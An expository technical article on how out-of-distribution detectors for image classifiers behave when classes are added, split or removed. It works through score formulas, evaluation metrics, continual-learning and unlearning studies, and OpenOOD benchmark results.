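# Out-of-distribution detection when the set of known classes changes

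## How a detector decides that an input belongs to no known class

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector works alongside a classifier and rejects inputs for which the classifier has no correct label. For example, a classifier trained to identify types of skin lesion may be given a clinic photograph of a condition that was not in its training data. The detector should flag that photograph before anyone acts on the classifier's guess. Most OOD detection research assumes that the classifier's list of classes is fixed, but in practice people add, split and remove classes, and each change alters which inputs the detector should reject.

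A very small classifier is enough to show the basic difficulty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks and on nothing else. It labelled about 95% of test images from those classes correctly. Then they gave it pictures of dogs. The network has three outputs, one number per class, which researchers call logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

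$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$, and $K$ is the number of classes, in this case three. The probabilities always add up to 1, so if those for airplane and truck are low, the one for cat must be high. No output represents "something else", so the classifier has to give a dog one of the three labels.

Training also didn't require the network to separate dogs from cats. Its features, the numbers in the last layer before the logits, overlapped almost entirely for the two animals. A standard detector that measures distances between features reached an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the whole approach is misconceived, because a classifier learns only what distinguishes its own classes. But the dogs are a hard case, and detectors of the same general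 type do well on many easier ones.

The known classes, or in-distribution (ID) classes, are those a classifier has been trained to name at a given time. An unknown-class input belongs to none of them. Both terms depend on the classifier's current list of classes, so a dog is an unknown-class input for the three-class network but a known-class input for a classifier with "dog" among its labels.

The literature distinguishes semantic shift, where an input belongs to a new class, from covariate shift, where a known class looks different. Many papers call both "out-of-distribution", but they require different responses. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, gives the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which a classifier with a dog class should still label as a dog. When an input belongs to a new class, the classifier has no correct label to assign,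 however robust it is.

### Five scores

A detector gives each input $x$ a numerical score $S(x)$ and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. It accepts the input if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and rejects it otherwise. The sign convention varies between papers; below, a higher score means that the input is more like the known classes.

The oldest of the common scores for neural networks is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*:

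$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p(c \mid x)$$

The maximum softmax probability depends on the list of known classes in two ways, because the maximum is taken over those classes and the softmax denominator sums over them. Its absolute value is a poor guide to whether an input belongs to a known class. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The probability is more useful for ranking inputs, since those from unknown classes still tend to score lower than those from known ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained text classifiers with some subjects left out and used those subjects as unknown classes. The AUROC was 95% for one set of news stories with 12 of 52 subjects left out, but only 75% for a collection of newsgroup posts with 5 of 20 left out.

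The maximum logit skips the softmax:

$$S_{\text{ML}}(x) = \max_c \, f_c(x)$$

To score an input, the maximum-logit method only takes the maximum over the known classes, although training still sets their logits against one another. Softmax, by contrast, discards the overall level of the logits. Logits of (10, 2, 1) and (4, −4, −5) give identical probabilities, with a top value of 0.9995, but the maximum logit falls from 10 to 4. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) describes a further problem with softmax when the list of similar classes is long. It may spread the probability for a familiar image over several of these classes, which lowers the top value. In the paper's tests, switching from softmax to maximum logit raised average AUROC by only 0.14 points with the ten classes of the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, but from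 76.0% to 85.8% with the 365 scene classes of Places365.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use all the logits together. Their energy is lower for familiar inputs, so the score is the negative energy:

$$S_{\text{E}}(x) = T \log \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{f_c(x)/T}$$

The temperature $T$ is usually 1, which makes the score the logarithm of the softmax denominator, or "log-sum-exp". The score depends on the list of known classes because each class adds a positive term to the sum. At $T=1$ the score lies between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus $\log K$. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability is exactly $S_{\text{ML}} - S_{\text{E}}$. Both terms tend to be high for known classes, so the subtraction cancels much of the signal. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave softmax scores of 1.0 to an image of a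 known class and 0.99 to a photographed house number, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, using energy instead of the softmax score reduced the average share of unknown images accepted from 51% to 33% over six sets. For images of textures, however, the AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

All three scores rely on the fact that inputs from unknown classes tend to give flatter logits, with a lower maximum and higher values for the remaining classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes this pattern directly. A particular unknown class may not follow it.

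The other two scores look at features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat each known class as a cloud of points in feature space. With $h(x)$ for the features of $x$, they compute a mean $\mu_c$ for each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all the classes share:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (h(x_i)-\mu_c)(h(x_i)-\mu_c)^{\top}$$

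$N_c$ is the number of training examples of class $c$ and $N$ the number overall. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives less weight to distance in directions where members of the same class vary a lot. This detector, the one that failed on the dogs, depends on the list of classes through the class means and through $\Sigma$, which pools the spread of every class around its own mean.

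Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, drop the assumption that classes form clouds of one shape. They scale every feature vector to length 1, writing $z(x) = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, and sort the stored training examples by distance from the new input. The score is the negative distance to the $k$-th nearest:

$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = -\lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

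The nearest-neighbour score used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The formula contains no class labels, but the known classes affect the score indirectly, through the choice of stored examples and through the network, which learned its features by separating those classes. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, at a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, the nearest-neighbour score accepted 29% of unknown images on average, against 38% for Mahalanobis distance. The results varied widely between datasets. Mahalanobis distance accepted 9% of house numbers and 84% of Places365 scenes, while the nearest-neighbour score accepted 28% and 48%. A ranking of detectors therefore depends heavily on which unknown classes the tester chooses.

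### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC is the probability that a random known-class input scores higher than a random unknown-class input, counting ties as half (survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, 2025). FPR95 is the share of unknown-class inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of known-class inputs.

Suppose a detector scores 20 known-class images and 5 unknown-class images. Eighteen of the known-class images score 8, one scores 5 and one scores 2. The unknown-class images score 7, 6, 4, 3 and 1. There are 100 possible pairs of a known-class and an unknown-class image. The known-class image scores higher in 90 of the pairs that include an image at 8, three that include the image at 5 and one that includes the image at 2, so the AUROC is 94%. The highest threshold that still accepts 19 of the 20 known-class images is 5. It also accepts the unknown-class images at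 7 and 6, which are two of the five, so the FPR95 is 40%. Someone who saw only the AUROC would probably think better of the detector than someone who saw both figures.

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 tests a threshold chosen beforehand. AUROC uses no single threshold, and FPR95 sets its threshold from the test scores being evaluated so that the detector accepts 95% of known-class inputs. If all 25 scores in the example dropped by 4, AUROC would still be 94% and FPR95 still 40%, but a detector already in service with its threshold at 5 would reject every known-class image. The benchmark *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which concerns anomalies in reinforcement learning, includes a similar warning that a deployed detector operates at one threshold, while AUROC summarises the ranking over all thresholds.

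In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) show how much the choice of threshold can matter. They tested ODIN, a detector that refines the softmax score, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. With a threshold that rejected 5% of known images, it accepted as known 4.3% of the unknown images from one dataset and 50.9% of house numbers. When they instead tuned the threshold on a separate set of unknown images, the detector accepted 17.0% of house numbers but rejected 19.6% of known images. They recommend that testers choose one threshold without looking at the final test sets and use it for all of them.

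Some papers, including one by Zhang and colleagues, define FPR95 differently. They count unknown-class inputs as the "positive" class, so their FPR95 is the share of known-class inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of unknown-class inputs. In the example above, catching all five unknown-class images means rejecting two of the 20 known-class images, so FPR95 is 10% under this definition and 40% under the other. AUROC is the same under both definitions.

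### What a detector needs from the training data

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) sorts detectors into inference-time and calibration-time types. An inference-time detector, such as maximum softmax probability, maximum logit or energy, computes its score from the trained classifier's outputs and stores nothing about the training data. A calibration-time detector first fits statistics to the features of training data, such as the means and covariance for the Mahalanobis score, or stores examples of them for the nearest-neighbour score. It therefore needs the training data or a summary of it, and the summary describes the features of one version of the network. Both types need a threshold, which developers usually set using only known-class data.

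Other methods change the training itself. The best known is outlier exposure, from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They collect auxiliary images that belong to none of the known classes and fine-tune the classifier to be maximally unsure about them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda_{\text{OE}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\left[H(U;\,p(\cdot \mid x'))\right]$$

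The first term is the ordinary classification loss. In the second, $H$ is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and $U$, the uniform distribution over the $K$ known classes. The weight of the second term is $\lambda_{\text{OE}}$, which is 0.5 for images. The auxiliary images must not overlap with the unknown images in the test, because otherwise the task becomes ordinary supervised classification. The AUROC of the softmax score rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100.

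The gains depend on the outliers. When Li and colleagues repeated the exercise for CIFAR-10 with a different auxiliary set, detection improved on most sets of unknown classes but not on handwritten digits, and accuracy on known classes with a changed appearance dropped by more than ten percentage points. They also tried adding a "none of these" class. A classifier for keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, correctly put bottles and cans in that class but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. Outliers can represent unknown classes that look like them, but nobody can collect examples of every class that might appear. An auxiliary image also stops being an outlier when its class is added to the list of known classes.

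### Learning classes in sequence

The most direct way to add a class to a classifier is to retrain it on all the old data plus the new. This takes a lot of computation, and the old data may no longer be available. Class-incremental learning (CIL) is the study of how to add classes without retraining on everything. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (Udayangani, Salim and colleagues, 2026) formulates CIL as learning a sequence of tasks. Each task is a group of classes with its own training data, and no class appears in two tasks. For example, CIFAR-100 can be split into ten tasks of ten classes each. After each task, one model has to sort test inputs among all the classes so far, without being told which task an input comes from.

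The central difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on later classes reduces performance on earlier ones. The classes share one set of weights. If the training data contain only the new classes, the loss does not measure performance on the old ones, and nothing stops the optimiser from overwriting weights they depend on. Freezing the weights protects the old classes but prevents the network from learning the new ones.

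A common remedy is a replay buffer, a small store of examples from earlier classes that the trainer mixes in with the new data. In the version that Gupta and colleagues describe, the loss for a new task is

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{new}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{buffer}}$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Their own buffer holds 2,000 images, against 50,000 in the full training set of CIFAR-100. Other methods penalise changes to important weights or add new parts to the network for each task. Udayangani and colleagues avoid the buffer altogether, on the grounds that privacy rules and limits on memory often forbid one. That choice also takes away the old examples from which a calibration-time detector would recompute its statistics.

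### The fixed-class assumption

Detectors of the standard kind come with an assumption about the list of classes that a sequence of tasks violates. Let $Y_{\text{train}}$ be the set of classes on which the classifier trained, $Y_{\text{fit}}$ the set whose examples supplied the detector's statistics and threshold, and $Y_{\text{test}}$ the set by which the tester labels inputs as known or unknown. Let $Y_{\text{use}}(t)$ be the set of classes that the system is supposed to name at time $t$ after deployment. The fixed-class assumption is that

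$$Y_{\text{train}} = Y_{\text{fit}} = Y_{\text{test}} = Y_{\text{use}}(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

The assumption that the list of known classes is fixed allows any number and kind of unknown classes to appear, and it allows known classes to become rarer or look different. It does not allow the list to change. If someone adds "dog" to the three-class network, the correct decision about a photograph of a dog changes from rejection to acceptance, even though the photograph is the same.

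## What happens to a working detector when one class is added

Adding a "dog" output to a classifier also changes the scores of inputs that have nothing to do with dogs. This is easiest to see if the developer freezes the old network, leaving every old feature and logit unchanged, and adds one output for the new class. The numbers in the examples below are made up for illustration.

### Old parameters held fixed

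Suppose a photograph of a cat has logits of 6 for cat, 1 for airplane and 0 for truck. Its maximum softmax probability is 0.991, so a detector with a threshold of 0.9 accepts it. A dog class is then added, and its logit for the same photograph is 4, which is plausible because cats look somewhat like dogs. Cat still has the highest logit, so the classifier still labels the photograph correctly. But the dog logit adds a term to the softmax denominator, which lowers the maximum softmax probability to 0.874, and the detector rejects the photograph.

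The energy score of the same photograph moves the other way, from 6.01 to 6.14, and the maximum logit stays at 6. To see that this holds in general, let $Z$ be the sum of $e^{f_c(x)}$ over the old classes, $m$ the highest old logit and $a$ the logit of the new class. Since $e^a$ is always positive,

$$\log(Z+e^{a}) > \log Z \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e^{m}}{Z+e^{a}} < \frac{e^{m}}{Z}$$

The first inequality holds for every input, so the energy score can only rise. The second holds for every input where an old class still has the highest logit, so the softmax score always falls for those inputs. If the new class has the highest logit, the top probability rises above its old value $p$ only when $a > m - \log(1-p)$. For the cat photograph, the dog logit would have to be above 10.7.

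At a fixed threshold, then, adding a class can make energy and maximum logit accept more inputs, but never fewer. Some of the newly accepted inputs will be members of the new class, as intended, but others may belong to no known class. The energy score rises by $\log(1+e^{a-S_{\text{E}}})$, where $S_{\text{E}}$ is the old score and $a$ is the new logit, so for a given $a$ the rise is largest for inputs with low old scores. A photograph of a ship with old logits of 2, 1 and 0 has an energy score of 2.41. If the dog output also gives it a 4, the score rises to 4.19, and a threshold of 4 that used to reject the ship now accepts it as a dog. The gap between the cat's score and the ship's shrinks from 3.60 to 1.95. AUROC can therefore get worse without a change to any old parameter, depending on how large a logit the new output gives ships.

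In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult (2014) warned that softmax probabilities become hard to interpret as classes are added, because each new class changes the normalising factor. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the maximum logit partly because logits are not normalised, so the number of classes does not affect them. This holds for each existing logit if the old parameters stay fixed, but the maximum can still rise because it is taken over more logits.

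Detection also got worse in experiments with longer lists of classes. For *MOS* (2021), researchers trained classifiers on between 50 and 1,000 randomly chosen classes from the image collection ImageNet, with 700 images per class. With the maximum softmax probability, FPR95 on photographs from the nature collection iNaturalist rose from 21.0% to 63.4%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports an average for the same baseline of 17.3% with 50 classes and 76.9% with 1,000. With the MOS method, which sorts similar classes into groups and gives each group its own softmax and an "others" output, FPR95 on iNaturalist rose by only 4.8 points. However, these experiments do not isolate the effect of the arithmetic above, because the researchers drew a new set of training images for each number of classes instead of adding outputs to a frozen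 network.

With Mahalanobis distance, a new class can change decisions about points far from it because it changes the shared covariance. Suppose the features are one-dimensional and the detector accepts squared distances up to 4. Two classes of equal size each have variance 1, so the pooled variance is 1. A point 3 units from its nearest mean has a squared distance of $3^2/1 = 9$, and the detector rejects it. Adding a third class of the same size, far from both classes and the point, with variance 7 raises the pooled variance to $(1+1+7)/3 = 3$. The point's squared distance falls to $3^2/3 = 3$, so the detector now accepts it. If the new class instead had variance 0.1, the pooled variance would fall to 0.7. The squared distance of a point 1.8 units from its nearest mean would then rise from 3.24, which the detector accepts, to 4.63, which it rejects.

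As long as the features stay frozen, updating the covariance takes no old images. The developer needs only the old covariance and the class sizes:

$$\Sigma_{\text{new}} = \frac{N\,\Sigma_{\text{old}} + n\,\Sigma_{K+1}}{N+n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples of the new class and $\Sigma_{K+1}$ is the covariance of those examples. If a developer added the new mean but kept the old covariance, the detector would still accept every input it accepted before and might accept more, because its score is a maximum over the class means.

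Adding examples to a nearest-neighbour detector's bank never shrinks the region it accepts, provided $k$ and the threshold stay fixed. Let $r$ be the distance from an input to its $k$-th nearest stored example. After the addition, the $k$ old examples are still within $r$, so the new $k$-th distance cannot be larger than $r$. For example, let $k = 3$ and let the three nearest stored examples lie at distances 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. A new example at 0.4 reduces the third-nearest distance to 0.5, so a detector with a threshold of 0.6 now accepts an input it used to reject. The argument fails if the bank has a fixed size and new examples replace old ones.

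*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes detectors that keep learning during use by adding the most familiar-looking inputs to their bank of known examples. Any unknown-class input added by mistake can widen the accepted region around itself, and later additions never narrow that region.

### How many flags are right

Adding a class makes a detector less useful to the people who check its flags, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose 1,000 inputs arrive, of which 950 belong to known classes and 50 do not. The detector flags 5% of the known-class inputs and 60% of the unknown-class ones. Then the developer adds a class that accounts for 30 of the 50 unknown-class inputs.

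| | Known inputs | Unknown inputs | Known inputs flagged | Unknown inputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 950 | 50 | 47.5 | 30 | 39% |
| After | 980 | 20 | 49 | 12 | 20% |

AUROC and FPR95 are the same in both rows because neither depends on how common unknown inputs are. But reviewers now go through five flags for each unknown input they find, up from about two and a half, and *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out that each flag requires a review. To return to 39% precision while still catching 60% of unknown inputs, the detector would have to flag only 1.9% of known inputs, down from 5%.

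Part of this drop reflects an improvement, since fewer unknown inputs are left to find. But the two rates need not stay the same. If the added class was easy to detect and supplied 25 of the 30 correct flags, the detector catches only 5 of the remaining 20 unknown inputs. If it still flags 5% of known inputs, only 9% of its flags would be correct.

### When the network changes too

Developers usually train the network further on the new class, which also changes the old features and logits. They may need to recompute the stored features, statistics and threshold, revise the auxiliary outliers, and relabel the test set.

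After training, the developer has to pass the stored images through the new network again, which is impossible if only their old feature vectors remain. Class means go out of date too. Suppose an old class has variance 1 and the detector accepts points within 2 units of its mean. If the features follow a normal distribution, the detector rejects about 5% of the class. If further training moves the whole class by 2 units and the stored mean isn't updated, the detector rejects about half of the class, even though the classifier may still label all of those images correctly.

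Gupta and colleagues conclude that calibration-time detectors need to be recalibrated after every task. In their benchmark, each calibration uses the current task's data and updates the statistics for the new classes without recomputing those from earlier tasks. This avoids the need for old data, but the old classes' means still come from an earlier version of the network. A replay buffer makes it possible to re-estimate those means, but only roughly, since a buffer of, for example, 2,000 images spread evenly over 100 classes holds just 20 per class.

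The threshold needs to be set using examples from every current class. The old threshold may be too strict, since Udayangani and colleagues note that classifiers trained in sequence can be less confident about known inputs than those trained once. A threshold set using only the new class ignores the old classes. One set using replayed images is likely to be too high, because the network has trained on those images and probably scores them higher than fresh images of the same classes.

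*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that resetting the threshold from unlabelled inputs alone cannot work in general. The proof constructs two situations, one in which the known classes drift harmlessly and one in which unknown inputs resembling the outer edge of the known classes mix in. The unlabelled inputs have exactly the same distribution in both, so no rule that uses only those inputs can distinguish the two situations, and somebody has to label at least some of the inputs.

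Test labels are the easiest item to update and also to forget. In the protocol that Udayangani and colleagues use, the test images of the next task count as unknown until the network learns that task, and as known afterwards. If the added class is dogs, a tester who kept the old labels would count every correctly accepted dog image as an error.

### Auxiliary outliers that later become classes

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about auxiliary images, which must not belong to any of the known classes. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024) states this requirement as an empty intersection between the auxiliary and known-class datasets, and *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection by Self-Distillation and Negative Sampling* (2022) notes that people have to remove any overlap by hand.

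If dogs are in the auxiliary set and "dog" becomes a known class, the two parts of the training loss pull in opposite directions. The classification term rewards a probability of 1 for dog. The outlier term rewards equal probabilities for all $K+1$ classes. Let $r$ be how often dog images of a given kind occur in the auxiliary set relative to the labelled training set, and let $\lambda_{\text{OE}}$ be the weight of the outlier term. Minimising the combined loss for such an image gives

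$$p(\text{dog}\mid x) = \frac{1+\lambda_{\text{OE}}\,r/(K+1)}{1+\lambda_{\text{OE}}\,r}$$

With four classes, the usual weight of 0.5 and $r = 1$, the best achievable probability is 0.75, so a detector with a threshold of 0.9 would reject every dog that the network had learned perfectly. At $r = 0.1$ the best achievable probability is 0.964, so a few dogs in the auxiliary set do little harm. The harm depends on how much of the auxiliary set the new class makes up.

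One remedy is to search the auxiliary set for members of the new class, remove them and train again. Some methods try to automate the search. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a benchmark, SCOOD, whose auxiliary images include some from known classes by design. It also describes earlier methods that use clustering to pick those images out. Such filters look for members of the currently known classes, so they have to run again whenever a class is added. Cleaning the set also doesn't help a frozen network, which has already learned to produce flat logits for dogs.

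### Splitting a class

A developer may also split an existing class, for example by replacing "dog" with individual breeds. If the new classes cover everything the old one did, the detector should accept the same inputs as before, but its scores can still change.

In the earlier example, an image had logits of 6, 1 and 0. If its top class is split into two subclasses that the network cannot tell apart for this image, each might get a logit of $6-\log 2 = 5.31$. The energy score then remains 6.01, but the maximum softmax probability drops from 0.991 to 0.495 and the maximum logit drops from 6 to 5.31. A detector can recover the old softmax score by adding the two subclass probabilities before applying the threshold, because it does not have to identify which kind of dog the image shows.

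Splitting a class in two can make a detector based on Mahalanobis distance reject points it used to accept. Suppose the two halves of a class have means at −2.5 and 2.5 and a variance of 1 each. Treated as one class, they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 7.25. After the split, there are two means and the pooled variance is 1. The squared distance of a point halfway between the means rises from 0 to 6.25, so a cut-off of 4 now rejects what used to be the most typical point. This is an improvement if the point comes from an unknown class, but a loss if it is an unusual member of the old one. The nearest-neighbour score uses no labels, so it stays the same as long as the network does.

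The granularity of the labels also matters during training. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) compared training on the same data with coarse and fine labels. The effect varied between detectors, and one called Relation did much worse with coarse labels.

Real revisions of a class list can mix several kinds of change. Mapillary Vistas, a dataset of street scenes, grew from 66 classes to 116, by the count in *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2022). The revision split some classes, merged parts of others, and divided up a catch-all class of ignored objects, so that traffic islands, for instance, got their own label. For a detector, dividing up the catch-all class adds classes rather than splitting known ones.

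Lin and colleagues found that, with a fixed labelling budget after such a revision, it is better to label new images with the new classes than to relabel old ones. On iNaturalist, where 123 coarse classes became 810 species, fine-tuning the old network on the new labels reached 73.6% accuracy, against about 65% for training from scratch. Adding the old images with their coarse labels raised accuracy to 84.3%, close to the 84.5% that full relabelling would have given. These experiments did not measure rejection. The strategy would be harder to use with a Mahalanobis detector, since an image labelled only "dog" cannot contribute directly to the mean of any breed.

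A split can also leave a remainder that keeps the old label. In an example from *CLEO* (Muralidhara, Bukhari and colleagues, 2024), "bird" and "frog" are split off from "animal", which then contains only cats and dogs. The meaning of "animal" has narrowed, so its old mean and covariance are wrong. The paper's method trains the new network to imitate the old one without access to the old data. It adds up the new network's probabilities for the subclasses and the remainder, and matches the total to the old network's probability for the original class. Otherwise the loss would penalize the new network for correctly classifying a bicycle as "bicycle" where the old one had only "vehicle".

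### Retiring a class

When a class is removed from the list, the detector must start rejecting inputs that the network was trained to recognize. The obvious first step is to delete the class's output. If the other parameters stay fixed, this has the opposite effect of adding a class. The energy score can only fall, and the softmax score rises whenever the top class is one that remains. For inputs from the removed class, the scores depend heavily on whether a similar class remains. Suppose a photograph of a car has logits of 9 for car, 6 for truck and 0 for frog, which gives car a probability of 0.952. Without the car output, the network labels it a truck with probability 0.998, so the wrong label gets a higher softmax score than the right one did. The energy score falls from 9.05 to 6.00, but that may still be above the threshold.

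Retraining from scratch without the class does not solve the problem either. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, retrained CIFAR-10 networks without automobiles and then tested them on automobiles. They fitted a simple classifier to the truck logit to separate trucks from the other remaining classes, and it classified 90% of the automobiles as trucks. The retrained networks favoured similar classes even more strongly than the renormalised probabilities of the original network did. The experiment tested for leaked information about removed classes, not OOD detection, but a detector that uses the maximum-logit score is more likely to accept an input as in-distribution when its truck logit is high.

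Most research on removing classes, known as class unlearning, aims for a network that behaves as if it had never seen the class. That goal is wrong, or at least insufficient, for a detector, because a network that has never seen a car may well classify it as a truck. The network's features are often good enough to distinguish the removed class. In *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026), new classifiers fitted to the features of a network retrained without dogs could still identify dogs. In a dataset of three-dimensional shapes, the nearest training examples to a piano were all pianos, even though the network had been retrained without them. A nearest-neighbour detector would keep accepting pianos as long as they stayed in its bank, regardless of any changes to the classifier.

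Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, found that after several unlearning methods, the removed class can be recovered without any real images. They generated random feature vectors, relabelled the ones the classifier was least confident about as the removed class, and retrained only the last layer. With some methods, this recovered more of the class than the same procedure did on a network never trained on that class. They also report that when the classifier assigns images of the removed class to a remaining class, its confidence is much lower than for genuine members of that class, a difference a detector could use.

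Peng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Boundary*, tested retirement directly, with the requirement that the detector reject the removed classes. They started from a network trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned a small set of added weights with two losses. One lowers the log-sum-exp over the remaining classes for images of the removed classes, which amounts to pushing their energy score down. The other keeps images of the remaining classes close to their own class representatives. The detector was Mahalanobis distance. These are the results after removing ten classes, with 50 epochs of training:

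| Method | Removed-class images accepted (FPR95) | Accuracy on remaining classes | Images from other datasets accepted (average FPR95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 83.5% | 74.5% | 41.0% |
| Retraining on a limited budget | 94.9% | 40.1% | 70.9% |
| Fine-tuning with random labels | 46.8% | 73.2% | 42.7% |
| Raising the loss on removed classes | 76.5% | 71.5% | 44.8% |
| Peng and colleagues' method | 39.2% | 74.9% | 40.0% |

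The detector improved greatly on the original network without losing accuracy or the ability to reject other datasets, but it still accepted about four in ten images from classes it was supposed to reject. Random labels, a much cruder method, came fairly close. With five classes removed and 25 epochs, the two methods were only 1.5 percentage points apart (39.4% and 37.9%). The retrained networks reached an accuracy of only 40%, which shows that they had barely learned the remaining classes, so the retraining row is not evidence against retraining in general. Peng and colleagues also give identical retraining figures for 25 and 50 epochs, which is odd because this baseline was supposed to get as many epochs as the other methods.

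Removing a second group of classes can undo the removal of the first. When Peng and colleagues removed ten classes and then ten more by updating the same added weights, FPR95 for the first ten rose back to 84.0%, about where it had been before any removal. Using separate weights for the second removal, and penalising overlap with the first set of weights, kept FPR95 at 42.1% for the first ten classes and 41.2% for the second ten.

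## OpenOOD: the standard benchmark with a fixed list of classes

OpenOOD tests each detector on a fixed list of known classes, so it doesn't cover the additions, splits and removals described above. Its developers wanted to make results comparable. Zhang and colleagues looked at the test settings of more than 100 papers on OOD detection and open-set recognition and found that the datasets varied from paper to paper. Some methods had also been trained or tuned on unknown images from the final test, which makes a detector look better than it is.

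### Datasets and rules

Version 1.5 has four benchmarks, each with its own list of known classes:

| Known classes | Near unknown images | Far unknown images | Images for outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 |
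| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ImageNet-800 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | none |

Near images are harder to tell from the known classes than far ones. For the two CIFAR lists, Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets by content. Near images show objects, as CIFAR images do, while far images show digits, textures or scenes. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K are too varied to sort by content, so they sorted those datasets by how badly detectors did on them. The gap between near and far results on ImageNet therefore comes partly from this sorting.

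An unknown image must not show a known class. The developers left out 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. For ImageNet, they chose datasets that other researchers had already selected for this purpose. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of the larger collection ImageNet-21K, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked images. Anyone who adds a class would have to repeat this work, because it is specific to one list of known classes.

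To test a detector on CIFAR-10, the tester first trains a small image network, ResNet-18, on the 50,000 training images in three separate runs. The tester then tunes the detector's settings on a validation set of 1,000 known images and 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that don't appear in the final test. The tester then computes the AUROC for each unknown dataset against the remaining 9,000 known images and averages the results within the near and far groups. For ImageNet-1K, the benchmark uses networks that are already trained, mainly the larger ResNet-50, because training takes a lot of computation.

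The rules also cover outlier exposure. In the first version of OpenOOD, the auxiliary images shared classes with the unknown test images, and version 1.5 corrects this. Zhang and colleagues built the auxiliary set TIN-597 by taking the 1,000 ImageNet classes and removing the 200 in Tiny ImageNet and another 203 related to CIFAR classes. They provide no auxiliary set for ImageNet-1K because they had difficulty finding images that don't overlap with the test images.

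### Main results

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods. Some compute a score from an ordinary classifier, while others change the training, add auxiliary images or alter the training images. These are the AUROCs for the scores introduced earlier and two other methods, with the near result before the slash and the far result after it:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
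|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 / 91.1 | 81.1 / 79.7 | 82.9 / 91.1 | 76.5 / 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 / 89.7 | 58.7 / 69.4 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
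| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
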